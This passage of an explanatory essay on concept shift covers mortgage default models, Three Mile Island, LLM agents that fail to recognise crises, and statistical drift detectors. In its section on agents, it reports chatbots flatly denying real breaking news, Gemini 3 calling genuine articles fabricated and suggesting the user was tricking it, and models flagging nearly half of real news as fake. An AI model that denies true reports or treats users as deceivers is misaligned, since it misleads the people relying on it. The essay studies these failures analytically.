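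To test the idea, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as lenders sold more of their loans. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and loans that were large relative to the value of the house, for whom an interview would have been most useful. They were smaller for borrowers who had documented their income and assets. As a check, the researchers fitted a model to part of the early period and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000. Its errors averaged about zero, so the method does not produce such a shortfall on its own.

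These inputs did change, but an observer could easily have found them reassuring. The average credit score rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, which would normally mean safer borrowers. Loans also grew relative to house values, which suggested more risk. The clearest warning was the share of loans with little or no documentation, which rose from about 25% to about 45%. That increase gives a PSI of roughly 0.18 over the nine years, which is still a small change by the banks' rule, and a monitor that compared each year with the one before would have measured a much smaller change.

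The interest rate on a loan seems to have become less informative while its values still looked ordinary. It used to reflect the lender's private judgement of the borrower. In 1997, the credit score and the relative size of the loan together explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates, but in 2006 they explained almost 50%. The rate increasingly contained information already in the score, and Seru and colleagues found that it became a worse predictor of default as sales of loans to investors grew.

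Rajan and colleagues found evidence that falling house prices, which make borrowers more likely to default, don't explain all of the prediction error. Their early model already predicted too few defaults on loans issued between 2001 and 2004, when prices were rising. About half of the error remained in a stricter version that used more recent loans and included the change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan was issued.

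A default model already allows for the mix of borrowers, because it predicts more defaults when more of them have low scores. If it still predicts too few, the most likely reason is that borrowers with the same attributes now default more often, whether because prices fell or because nobody had interviewed them. Both halves of the error are therefore mostly concept shift, so neither half alone is the Y|X share. The stricter test separates the causes of the shift. Some of the error may also come from combinations of attributes that were rare before 2001 and on which the early model had little data.

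The loan file did not show who would bear the loss if the borrower defaulted. Market figures showed that lenders were selling more of their loans, but the default models did not include this as a variable. Default records could also have exposed the problem. The researchers counted defaults within 24 months, so the record for loans issued in 2001 was complete by the end of 2003. In November 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. By then, an index based on top-rated subprime securities had been falling for four months, and its total decline would reach about 45%.

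This shift built up over years before the crisis, when few people had reason to complain, and the crisis was partly when the resulting losses appeared. A monitor designed to catch a sudden break in March or September would have been poorly suited to detecting such a gradual change. Rajan and colleagues also link the shift to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships found in past data can fail once people's incentives change. The default models may have contributed to that change in incentives. Investors who trusted the scores paid for loans based on them, so lenders supplied loans that scored well.

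### The water gauge at Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is probably the best-known case of a familiar reading coming to mean the opposite of what it usually meant, though it involved no machine learning. The main account is the October 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which the mathematician John Kemeny chaired.

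At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that helped carry heat away from the reactor stopped. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

The operators had no instrument that measured the depth of water over the reactor's core. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system that holds water below a cushion of steam. This works in normal operation because the rest of the system is full whenever the level in the tank is high. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the tank, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water.

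About two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started emergency pumps that together supplied about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, and the gauge showed its level rising, so they shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity. Somebody closed a backup valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the first valve had stuck. Inspections in the following decade found that about half of the core had melted.

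The operators did not know the valve's position. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the command to close it, whether or not the valve had actually closed. The hot pipe leading away from the valve should have suggested a leak, but a leaking valve had kept that pipe hot for some time before the accident. The operators had learned to discount the heat, much as hospital staff might discount a detector that is always in alarm.

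The pressure was far too low for a system full of water, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, so a monitor that looked for novelty would have found plenty. But one reading seemed to show that the system was full of water when it was not. The automatic system did better than the operators because it acted on the pressure, whose meaning had not changed.

The same kind of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency pumps as the pressurizer filled. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that the same mistake could be serious elsewhere, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

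No one can compute a Y|X share for a single accident, since there is only one outcome and no distribution to compare. The commission instead concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. By that standard, nearly all the damage came through the misread gauge. But the accident would also have been minor if the valve had closed. Two causes can each be necessary for all of the damage, so shares calculated this way don't add up to 100% and aren't comparable to the percentages in the census testbed.

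### What anyone could estimate, and what no one can

A researcher can estimate how much of the damage came through changed meaning for one system in one crisis if the operator kept the inputs, has the outcomes from before and during the crisis, and did not change the data format partway through. Some existing records meet these conditions, such as those of the emergency department near Perth, which include the outcome of every visit from 2016 to 2023. A researcher could split the model's errors there in the first quarter of 2022 into the part that came from a different mix of patients and the part that came from changed outcomes for similar patients. The same split is possible for electricity demand forecasts, because meters record the actual demand within the day.

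The share of the damage attributed to concept shift may vary widely with the choice of order mix when the damage is measured in money instead of errors. The method accepts any measure of loss, so the wholesaler can use its profit. With 40% large orders and the crisis unpaid rates, it goes from a profit of $15,400 per 1,000 orders to a loss of $27,000, a change of $42,400. Concept shift accounts for 80% of this change on the shared mix, 62% on the old mix and 106% on the new mix. At the old unpaid rates, the extra large orders would have raised profit to $17,800, so an operator who noticed only the rise in large orders might have ordered more stock. The share on the new mix exceeds 100% because concept shift erased that gain as well as causing the whole fall in profit.

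The share of damage due to changed meaning is undefined for inputs that the crisis created. A message about an unprecedented closure, or a claim code for a new disease, has no earlier meaning that could have changed. The method counts the resulting loss as coming from changed inputs, which is reasonable for assessing detection because a monitor could have registered the new inputs.

We cannot currently estimate the share of damage that came through changed meaning in crises generally. That would require a list of crises that were not chosen for being interesting, and measurements of how each one affected the systems in use at the time. France's lockdown, the mortgage market and Three Mile Island are well documented because somebody thought a familiar signal had misled people. They show that changed meaning can do a great deal of damage, and in the mortgage market the errors built up for years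 before the crisis. The inputs changed in all three cases. Demand fell during the lockdown, undocumented loans multiplied in the mortgage market, and pressure dropped at Three Mile Island. Only the drops in demand and pressure were sudden enough to set off an ordinary alarm.

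## Whether systems that read text would recognise a crisis

The mortgage default models and the French electricity forecasts each used a fixed set of numbers, so a fact outside that set could not affect them directly. A language-model agent, which connects a large language model to tools such as an email account, a web browser or a payment system, is less restricted. It reads ordinary writing, in which a supplier can mention anything, and it can look up more information.

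The underlying model has also learned from a huge amount of text, which almost certainly includes accounts of past bank runs. The wholesaler's system failed because no buyer's bank had frozen during the years its records covered. A language model might do better, because it doesn't need examples from those records to predict that a company that can't access its money will pay late.

### Where the answer comes from

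Liu and colleagues conjecture that concept shift is rarer in text and images because of how researchers usually get their labels. Someone looks at a picture or reads a sentence and writes down the answer, so the input must have contained most of what that person needed.

This reasoning depends on where the answer comes from, not on whether the input is text. The question "Does the sender want to be paid early?" has the same answer in a banking crisis as in any other month, because the supplier's email contains the answer. "Will the goods arrive if we pay?" depends partly on the supplier's bank, which the email may not mention. A crisis can therefore cause concept shift for the second question but not the first, even if the email's wording is the same. Agents that act for a business mostly need answers to questions like the second, such as whether a payment will clear.

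Even human-written labels can shift if the labellers use knowledge from outside the text. A clerk marking suspicious emails would probably have judged a request to change bank details differently before and after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The conjecture is most likely to hold for questions that a reader could answer without knowing the date.

### One email at three levels

As in the original example, early payments become much riskier in the crisis. If the manufacturer's agent reads each email in a fresh session with no memory of the others, only the email itself could reveal this change, for instance through an explanation, an unusually urgent tone or a new account number. The supplier has good reason to leave out the explanation, since a customer who knew about the frozen bank would not pay.

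If the messages stay the same, the proof about input-based detectors also applies to the agent, and knowing about bank runs does not help it. The agent could refuse every early payment, but then it would also refuse them in ordinary months.

An agent that reads the whole mailbox over a week has more evidence. Suppose 100 messages arrive each week and the number of early-payment requests doubles from ten to 20. The PSI is too low for this to count as a substantial change, but if the messages are independent, 20 or more requests would occur by chance in only about one ordinary week in 500. The content of the messages might reveal more than the count. Customers may ask for longer to pay, a transfer may fail, and three unrelated suppliers that use the same bank may write on the same afternoon. Each event has an innocent explanation, but a language model could notice a connection between them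 that a monitor counting one type of message would miss.

To recognise a crisis, the agent needs to see the week's messages together. Many businesses may prefer to process emails one at a time because it is cheaper and keeps customers' information separate. Their agents would then be no better at recognising a crisis than one that had received a single message. Even an agent with the full mailbox would have nothing to notice if the suppliers hid their trouble well and the requests stayed at one in ten.

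With news and tools, the agent could find a report that the supplier's bank has stopped withdrawals, which is the hidden context from the third view. But before it pays, the agent has to search, find the report, treat it as genuine, and connect it to this supplier. If each of these four steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, the agent would complete all of them 41% of the time.

Searching may be the weakest step, because the agent decides whether to search based on its inputs. If the email looks ordinary, the agent will search no more often in the crisis than in any other week. The manufacturer can avoid this by having the agent read the news every morning or check the supplier's bank before every early payment.

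### Census rows written as sentences

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured whether a language model's general knowledge makes predictions hold up better under concept shift. They rewrote each person's census record as short sentences, one for each attribute. A language model turned the sentences into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 people from one state and tested it on people from another.

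They did this for 2,550 pairs of places and three questions: whether someone earns more than $50,000, lives at the same address as a year earlier, or has public health insurance. Most of the resulting 7,650 shifts were mainly concept shifts. They compared the results with those of other methods, including networks and decision trees that used the original table.

The researchers compared the methods only on shifts where the best one beat the runner-up by more than one point on a 100-point score. The embeddings came first in 85% of these cases for income and 78% for changes of address, but only 45% for insurance. When they tuned the network on 32 labelled people from the new state, the figures became 86%, 86% and 56%.

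Even the untuned networks' settings were chosen using 32 people from the new state whose outcomes were known. That is a small number, but a wholesaler in the first week of a crisis has no known outcomes from the new conditions.

In the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift, the embeddings beat a similar network trained on the table by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for changes of address, but did worse for insurance. Tuning on 32 people then added 5.4 points for insurance, compared with 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs.

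Zeng and colleagues also added Wikipedia text about each state's economy as context. After tuning, this raised the insurance score by an average of 1.4 points, and by 1.7 points in the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift, but it lowered the scores for changes of address. Background that GPT-4 wrote for each state had similarly mixed effects, and the researchers concluded that finding the right context takes considerable work.

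The design of the experiment may explain part of this. Each network trained on people from one state, so everyone in its training data had the same text about the economy. It therefore could not learn how its predictions should change in a different economy, just as the wholesaler's model could not learn from a column in which every bank was open. A language model that reads the context and answers directly might use it better. In the study's nearest comparison, GPT-4o mini answered from 32 labelled examples and did worse than the tuned embeddings, but it is a small model and now an old one.

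The researchers conjecture that embeddings help by making it easier to find one rule that works in both states. They used only one embedding model, and *Data Curation Matters* (2025) points out that this leaves open whether the result holds for others. The shifts were also between places in ordinary times, and an encyclopedia's description of a state's economy is a poor substitute for same-day news of a bank closure.

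### When the agent does not look

A new crisis always happens after a model's training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which uses questions about dated events to find where a model's knowledge stops, found that models differ widely in how often they decline to answer questions about later events. Gemma 3-4B declined 13% of these questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. Users can at least learn from a refusal that information is missing. *TiEBe* (2025) found that models recalled fewer notable events from 2023 to 2025 than from earlier years, and that most refused to answer more often. These benchmarks test memory, which a deployed agent can supplement by searching the web.

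A system that reads text may not recognise a crisis when it matters. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked the free, default versions of several chatbots about it, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and explained how someone might have become confused, and Perplexity gave a similar answer. Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

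Wired attributed the failure to the models' training cutoffs, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January. It searched the web and answered correctly, although its maker is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The researchers concluded that the system that decides when to search had failed. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources.

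The Tow Center's explanation is probably right, but its test is weak evidence because two days of extra coverage had made the news much easier to find. The two chatbots that answered correctly on the first morning are better evidence, because their answers show that the information was already available.

In that case, the user had at least asked about the event. The manufacturer's agent receives only a request for early payment, with no question about a bank run, so it has even less reason to search. The wrong answers also denied the event instead of admitting ignorance. If an employee told the manufacturer's agent that the supplier's bank had closed, an agent that behaved the same way might deny it and make the payment.

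### When the agent reads the report and rejects it

An agent can also find a true report and treat it as false. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The model kept giving the year as 2024. When Karpathy supplied news articles and images from 2025, its replies called them fabricated and suggested that he was trying to trick it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. The model accepted the date once it had access to current information, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

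This was one person's conversation, and it ended well once the model could search. But giving a model the date is not always enough. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case in which the system's instructions gave the correct date, but the model took it to be in the future and treated the user's writing about recent events as fiction. A commenter on *Gemini’s Hypothetical Present* wondered whether training models to resist planted instructions had made them treat anything strange as suspect, though nobody there tested the idea.

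Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, provide figures for newer models. They collected 975 passages of financial news, about a fifth of which they had invented, and showed them one at a time to four models. The genuine passages dated from 2026, after the models' training data ended. They gave each model the date on which to judge the passage and asked whether it was fabricated.

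The models flagged 98% of the invented passages as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 20% of the genuine news passages, GPT-5.6 42%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 53% and Claude Sonnet 5 68%. Overall, the models were therefore only about twice as likely to flag an invented passage as a genuine one. They did much better when told that exactly one of five passages was invented, picking the right one 94% of the time.

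The same researchers asked models to forecast share prices from an invented article, and only 4% to 6% of the models' written explanations questioned whether the event had happened. The instructions seem to matter a great deal, since models told to look for fabrication wrongly reported it in nearly half of the real news.

A company would probably tell its payments agent to watch for fraud, which might make the agent more likely to reject a true report of a bank failure, especially one that arrived by email. Telling it to trust what it reads would instead make it hold payments whenever somebody spread a rumour. Zhang and Stadie's genuine passages were also mostly ordinary market news, and a report of a nationwide banking collapse may seem less plausible to a model than a quarterly earnings story.

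*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that judged videos by their content alone and labelled a real construction accident as fake on the grounds that the injury was highly improbable. Another model, which could look for evidence, treated a lack of reports as proof that an event had not happened. In the first hours of a crisis there may be few reports to find. The researchers picked out these individual errors for discussion, so these examples don't show how often either mistake occurs.

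An agent can lose a payment because it doesn't look for reports of a crisis or because it reads a true report and dismisses it. A scheduled search would help with the first problem but not the second, which would need a source the agent has instructions to trust, such as a regulator's list of failed banks.

### Rules that change without notice

An agent might still infer from its results that something had changed. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 256 simulated tasks in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each task, the agent handles 12 batches of eight cases and chooses one of four actions for each case. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Before each batch, the agent can try out up to 16 cases of its own to learn the rule, and after each batch it receives its score.

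Between the fifth and eighth batches, the rule changes without notice. One attribute that mattered is replaced by another, and a third attribute's effect reverses. In one version of each task, the cases after the change come from the same distribution as those before it, which makes it a pure concept shift. In three other versions, the researchers selected the later cases so that a set share of them had a new best action.

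The researchers asked each agent to describe the rule before the change and again at the end, then graded how accurately the two descriptions captured what had changed. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 64 out of 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 48 and GPT-6 Luna 10. In 36% of the tasks that could be compared, the agent gave the same description both times.

Decisions also got worse. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, the six models that had learned something useful lost an average of 27 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

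The agents found it harder to recognize that a familiar attribute now had the opposite effect than to recognize that a new attribute mattered. They identified only the replacement in 18% of tasks and only the reversal in 4%. A reversal resembles what happened with the water gauge at Three Mile Island, where the operators also kept to the old interpretation.

These agents received their results after every batch, whereas the wholesaler waits eight weeks. The scores are therefore discouraging for agents that must notice a crisis from outcomes. But the simulated tasks had no news that could explain the change, so they didn't test the main advantage of an agent that reads text.

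Other recent tests also change the agent's surroundings partway through. *EvoArena* (2026) alters software interfaces, rules and users' preferences over time, because most benchmarks keep the environment fixed. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested five leading models on a puzzle with hidden rules and hazards that could spread during play. The models did clearly worse than their ordinary problem-solving suggested.

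In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), agents learned more slowly when a game's layout or characters changed but its rules did not, which is roughly the reverse of hidden change. They also reused previously successful strategies more often than human players did. If this carries over to office work, an agent might struggle with a redesigned order form, yet keep treating the old form the same way after its meaning changed.

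### A test with an ordinary-looking crisis

None of the tests found so far puts agents in a simulated societal crisis while their inputs look ordinary. The manufacturer's accounts would be a good setting for such a test. An agent would handle the same emails in two simulated versions of the same two months, with 100 messages a week, including ten requests for early payment. In one version, half of the suppliers' banks would freeze at the start, and the share of early payments that bought nothing would rise from one in 200 to one in ten.

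The emails ask for payment on next month's orders, so the agent would get no evidence from deliveries for about four weeks, and that is the period to score. An agent that paid every request in that time would make 40 early payments. It would lose about four of them per run in the crisis version, compared with about one every five runs in the ordinary version.

The researchers would run the test with the three levels of information. An agent that sees only single messages should behave the same in both versions, apart from chance. If it didn't, the messages would contain an unintended clue. An agent that sees the whole mailbox should also behave the same at first, unless the researchers added a second set of runs in which the number of requests rose or the suppliers' other messages changed. Among agents with access to news, some would receive the day's reports automatically and others would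 have to search for them.

For each run, the researchers would record whether the agent searched, whether a report of the bank freeze reached it, whether its reasoning treated the report as true, and whether it held the payment. This would separate agents that never saw the report from those that saw it and rejected it. The researchers would also need to count the good payments the agent held in the ordinary version, and include runs with news of a distant banking crisis that didn't affect the suppliers. Otherwise, an agent that refused every early payment would get the best score.

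Making the news convincing would be harder. The model might recognize a famous crisis, such as that of 2008, from its training data, and it might treat an invented one as fiction, as Gemini 3 did with real events. Zhang and Stadie's method could avoid both problems. They used archives of real news from after the models' training data ended, and first checked that every model answered "unknown" when asked about some 20 dated events from that period. A bank failure from that period would be both real and new to the model, but the researchers could run the test only after such a failure had happened.

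## What a monitor needs in order to see changed meaning

An agent that reads the news may learn of a bank failure before it pays anyone. But many systems don't read the news, and some crises won't be reported in time. In those cases, a monitor needs a signal besides the usual inputs that differs between a crisis and an ordinary week. The most direct one is the outcomes, which the wholesaler learns when its invoices fall due.

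### Betting on unpaid invoices

Nobody knows beforehand how many outcomes it will take to detect a change, and repeating an ordinary test after each new batch adds false alarms. A sequential test avoids both problems by updating its evidence after every outcome, much like a running bet. In the original example, the share of unpaid orders rises from 3.6% to 14%. The bet starts with $1. Each unpaid order multiplies the sum by 0.14/0.036, or 3.89, because unpaid orders are 3.89 times as common in the crisis. Each paid order multiplies it by 0.86/0.964, or 0.89. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

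0.036 × (0.14/0.036) + 0.964 × (0.86/0.964) = 0.14 + 0.86 = 1

A sum that is never negative and that neither grows nor shrinks on average is called a nonnegative martingale. According to a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, such a sum that starts at $1 has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. The wholesaler can therefore check the sum after every invoice for years and raise an alarm at $1,000, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm.

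In the crisis, the sum grows. The average logarithm of the multiplier is

0.14 × ln(0.14/0.036) + 0.86 × ln(0.86/0.964) = 0.190 − 0.098 = 0.092

so each settled order carries about 0.092 nats of evidence, a nat being the unit of evidence on a natural logarithmic scale. Since ln 1,000 is 6.9, the sum reaches $1,000 after about 75 settled orders. Around ten of those would be unpaid, compared with two or three in normal times. An unlucky run might need twice as many orders.

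At that point the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a crisis if the wholesaler initially thought a crisis and normal conditions equally likely. If it had initially put the chance of a crisis at 1%, the odds would be about 10 to 1.

The wholesaler would have to guess the crisis rate to set the multipliers, and a moderate guess is safer. If it guessed 10% instead of 14%, it would need about 82 orders, but if it guessed 30%, it would need about 320, because each paid order would shrink the bet too much.

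A bet that started long before the crisis would also be nearly worthless when the crisis came, because in normal times the sum shrinks by about 6% per order. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses an established remedy, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect places a new $1 bet at every order and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. This gives a weaker guarantee. With a threshold of 52,000, the wholesaler could expect at least 52,000 orders, or a year of trade, before a false alarm. It would then need about 120 settled orders to detect the crisis.

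*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that needs no guess about the crisis rate and no assumption about the type of shift. The test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the model's average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on its error in the old data by more than a chosen tolerance. Averaging since deployment makes the test slow after a long calm. After 50 quiet weeks, with a tolerance of one percentage point, the wholesaler would need another 5,300 settled orders for the average error to rise by that much.

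These calculations treat orders as independent, but a buyer with ten outstanding invoices may pay all of them or none. The wholesaler might then need 750 settled orders, ten times as many.

Even 750 orders arrive in less than a week, and the extra delay would cost about $7,400. Waiting for the first crisis invoices to fall due costs $88,000. Cutting the payment terms from eight weeks to four would therefore save the wholesaler far more than any improvement in the test.

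### Telling the two shifts apart

A rise in unpaid orders isn't enough by itself to show concept shift. If large orders grew from 20% to 40% of all orders while large and small orders each kept their old unpaid rates, the overall unpaid share would rise from 3.6% to 5.2%. The wholesaler might then wrongly conclude that its customers had become riskier and reject good orders.

Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to separate the two cases with a pair of conformal test martingales. Each test scores how strange a case's outcome is, using a measure such as the gap between the model's forecast and the truth. It then computes a p-value, the share of earlier scores at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test bets against this even spread, for example by multiplying its money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 turns $1 into $1.45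 and one of 0.95 turns it into $0.55. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is again 1, and Ville's theorem again limits false alarms.

An ordinary conformal test also raises an alarm when only the inputs have changed. WATCH adapts by giving more weight to earlier cases whose inputs have become more common. It estimates these weights with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If the weights capture a covariate shift, the p-values should still be evenly spread, so an alarm means either that P(Y|X) has changed or that the weights are wrong. The weights are likely to be wrong when the new inputs are unlike anything in the old data.

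The second test uses only the inputs, and its role is to show whether they have changed. Prinster and colleagues illustrate the combinations with a hypothetical hospital that predicts sepsis from a patient's age:

| What changes | Input-only test | Weighted test |
|---|---|---|
| More young adults, who were common in the old data | Alarm | No alarm |
| Patients much older than those in the old data | Alarm | Alarm |
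| A new strain of microbe that is especially severe in children | No alarm | Alarm |

The third row is a pure concept shift. But if the new strain also changed who came to the hospital, both tests would raise an alarm and WATCH would diagnose an extreme covariate shift, as in the second row. The pandemic may have changed both the mix of patients and their risk. The hospital might then collect records of unfamiliar patients when the real problem was a change in familiar patients' risk. The pair of tests is therefore most informative when the input-only test raises no alarm.

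Prinster and colleagues streamed 3,000 records from a survey of medical spending and made a harmless change to the mix of people after the 500th. An ordinary conformal test raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted test adapted to the change and raised none. When they introduced harmful concept shifts into three tabular datasets, the conformal tests took an average of 115 to 192 cases to detect them. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 475 to 813 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. These delays count only cases with known outcomes, so the wholesaler would have to add its eight-week wait for outcomes.

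The first four versions of the paper had an error in the theorem behind the false-alarm guarantee, which Prinster and colleagues have since corrected. The guarantee now requires that each new case not depend on the order in which earlier cases arrived. They say this holds automatically in the setting they tested, where cases are independent. It might not hold for a wholesaler whose buyers send orders in bursts.

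*Testing for concept shift online* (2020) presents conformal tests that respond only to concept shift. It also discusses tests that split exactly into two parts, one for concept shift and one for label shift. An epidemic of a familiar illness with its usual symptoms would affect only the label-shift part.

### Changes that leave the score alone

Conformal tests miss any change that leaves the distribution of their scores the same. Hallberg Szabadváry's two papers on these blind spots cover quite different kinds of shift, and only the second includes changes in meaning.

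In the first paper, from January 2026, x and y are bell-shaped variables that both average 0, and the best forecast of y is half of x. The score depends on how far y is from that forecast. Hallberg Szabadváry first moved both averages to 2. This was a concept shift that left the old forecast too low by one unit on average, and the test's sum passed 10 to the power of 255. Hallberg Szabadváry then moved the average of x to 20 and the average of y to 10. The new points were completely separate from the old ones, but the sum did not grow. The best forecast of y was still half of x, so P(Y|X) had not changed and the forecasts were as accurate as before.

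The change the monitor misses in this example is therefore a covariate shift, which does not harm the forecaster. But a company that wanted an alarm for any change in its data could add a second score that measures how far each point lies from the old averages.

In the second paper, some shifts that preserve the distribution of scores change P(Y|X). In one example, the best forecast of y is 0.8 times x, and the score records the size of the forecast's error but not its direction. Hallberg Szabadváry built new data in which the errors kept their usual sizes but y almost always fell below the forecast, and the test never raised an alarm. The inputs also moved in that example. If they had stayed the same, the change would have been a pure concept shift, and the test would still have missed it despite receiving every outcome.

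Individual forecasts would be no further from the truth than before, but their total would be much less accurate. With 100 forecasts, errors in both directions used to largely cancel, leaving the total typically about 6 units off. Once all the errors fell on one side, the total would be about 48 units too high. The bed counts near Perth were totals of this kind.

The wholesaler could face a similar problem if it tracked only the overall unpaid rate. Suppose every routine order were paid but 18% of large ones went unpaid. The overall rate would still be 3.6%, but profit per 1,000 orders would fall from $15,400 to $9,000, and every large order would lose money on average. A test that tracked the two types separately would detect this.

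Hallberg Szabadváry also demonstrated the effect with handwriting. The score was the confidence of a model trained to read digits, which depends only on the image, so the detector was input-based. Replacing the digits with ordinary letters set off the test quickly. But when Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit with a letter on which the model was almost equally confident, the test could not distinguish a stream of letters from a stream of digits.

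For any given shift, the likelihood ratio is a score with no blind spot. It compares how likely a case is after the shift with how likely it was before. The wholesaler's multipliers of 3.89 and 0.89 are likelihood ratios for one guess about the crisis. They work because they target a particular change, so somebody has to think of that change in advance. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several such scores to cover the most important possibilities.

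### Asking for a few outcomes

Outcomes are often available only if an expert examines each case. Pham and colleagues designed a detector called CDSeer that needs few of these outcomes. It runs a second model, the inspector, alongside the working model and raises an alarm when their predictions start to differ more often.

CDSeer trains the inspector on recent outcomes. It sorts the latest 1,000 cases into groups of similar ones and has an expert label one case from each group. The expert can swap a case for one in the same group that is easier to label. CDSeer keeps the 15 newest labels, extends them to similar cases, and retrains the inspector on the labeled cases. If the meaning of the inputs changes, the inspector starts to learn the new meaning while the working model still applies the old one.

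The most realistic test used a month of network data from Ericsson's routers. Equipment upgrades had twice changed what delay and stability readings indicated about congestion, while the mix of readings stayed the same. CDSeer detected both changes with 80 requests to the experts, and 71% of its alarms were correct. An earlier method, ECHO, also detected both, but it made 22,459 requests and only 14% of its alarms were correct. The data and software are proprietary, so outsiders can't check these results.

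ECHO collects labels when its model's confidence is low, which is a poor way to detect concept shift. On an artificial data set with two changes, the first of which reversed every label, ECHO collected labels for only 0.03% of cases because its model's confidence was rarely low. It detected half of the changes. CDSeer collected labels for 0.6% of cases regardless of confidence and detected 80% of the changes on average, though fewer than half of its alarms were correct.

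A design that needs even fewer outcomes has the same weakness as ECHO. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) first runs a test that uses no outcomes, and requests outcomes for a second test only if the first raises an alarm. This reduces false alarms, but as Yu and colleagues point out, the method can't detect more changes than the first test does. Under a pure concept shift, a first test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises no alarm 95 times out of 100, and in those cases the method doesn't request the outcomes that would reveal the crisis.

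Labeling a small percentage of cases is enough only if there are many cases. The wholesaler needs about 75 outcomes whether it handles 1,000 orders a week or a million. If it checked 0.6% of 1,000 orders, it would have six outcomes a week and need more than twelve weeks to collect 75.

No expert can say today whether a buyer will pay in eight weeks, either. The wholesaler could get early outcomes by putting a random 5% of its orders, or 50 a week, on one-week payment terms. It would have 75 results after two and a half weeks, when the crisis would have cost about $27,500 instead of $88,000. This assumes that the unpaid rate rises as much on these orders as on the others. Some buyers would object to the terms, and those most worried about cash might object first.

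### Assuming that errors stay where they were

When outcomes are unavailable, a detector can rely on an assumption instead. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict from the inputs where the working model will make large errors. They then track the share of cases with a high predicted error. An alarm means that the working model is probably receiving more of the kinds of case it handles badly.

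Their proof that this keeps false alarms rare depends on one explicit assumption, that flagged cases that turn out fine do not become more common than they were in the old data. A harmful pure concept shift can satisfy this assumption. Suppose the second model flags the wholesaler's large orders. Before the crisis, it flags 20 of every 100 orders, of which 18 are paid and 2 are not. In the crisis, it still flags 20, but only 14 are paid. Flagged orders that turn out fine have become rarer, so the assumption holds.

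The method's detection depends on a given type of input leading to errors as often as before, and that condition fails here. The method subtracts the old 18 points from the flagged 20, which gives a lower bound of 2% for unpaid orders. That bound is still true, but the real figure is 14%. The estimate doesn't change because the method's only new information is the share of flagged orders, which hasn't changed.

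Most of the tests used shifts that were visible in the inputs. The researchers withheld certain groups from a model's training data, such as houses above the median on some attribute, and later reintroduced them. Across four data sets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. These results are impressive because the second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors.

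Amoukou and colleagues also trained a model on each US state's 2014 income records and applied it to other states and years. Their method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were wrong. They did not examine whether the missed shifts were mostly concept shifts, but that is plausible because Liu and colleagues found that concept shift caused most of the large losses of accuracy between states.

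Ginsberg and colleagues look for disagreement between models and explicitly assume that P(Y|X) stays fixed. They train new classifiers to agree with the working model on old cases and disagree with it on new ones, but give one more agreement on an old case more weight than disagreement on every new case. If the new cases look like the old ones, the classifiers therefore have little room to disagree. The method then treats the working model as reliable, which is wrong after a pure concept shift.

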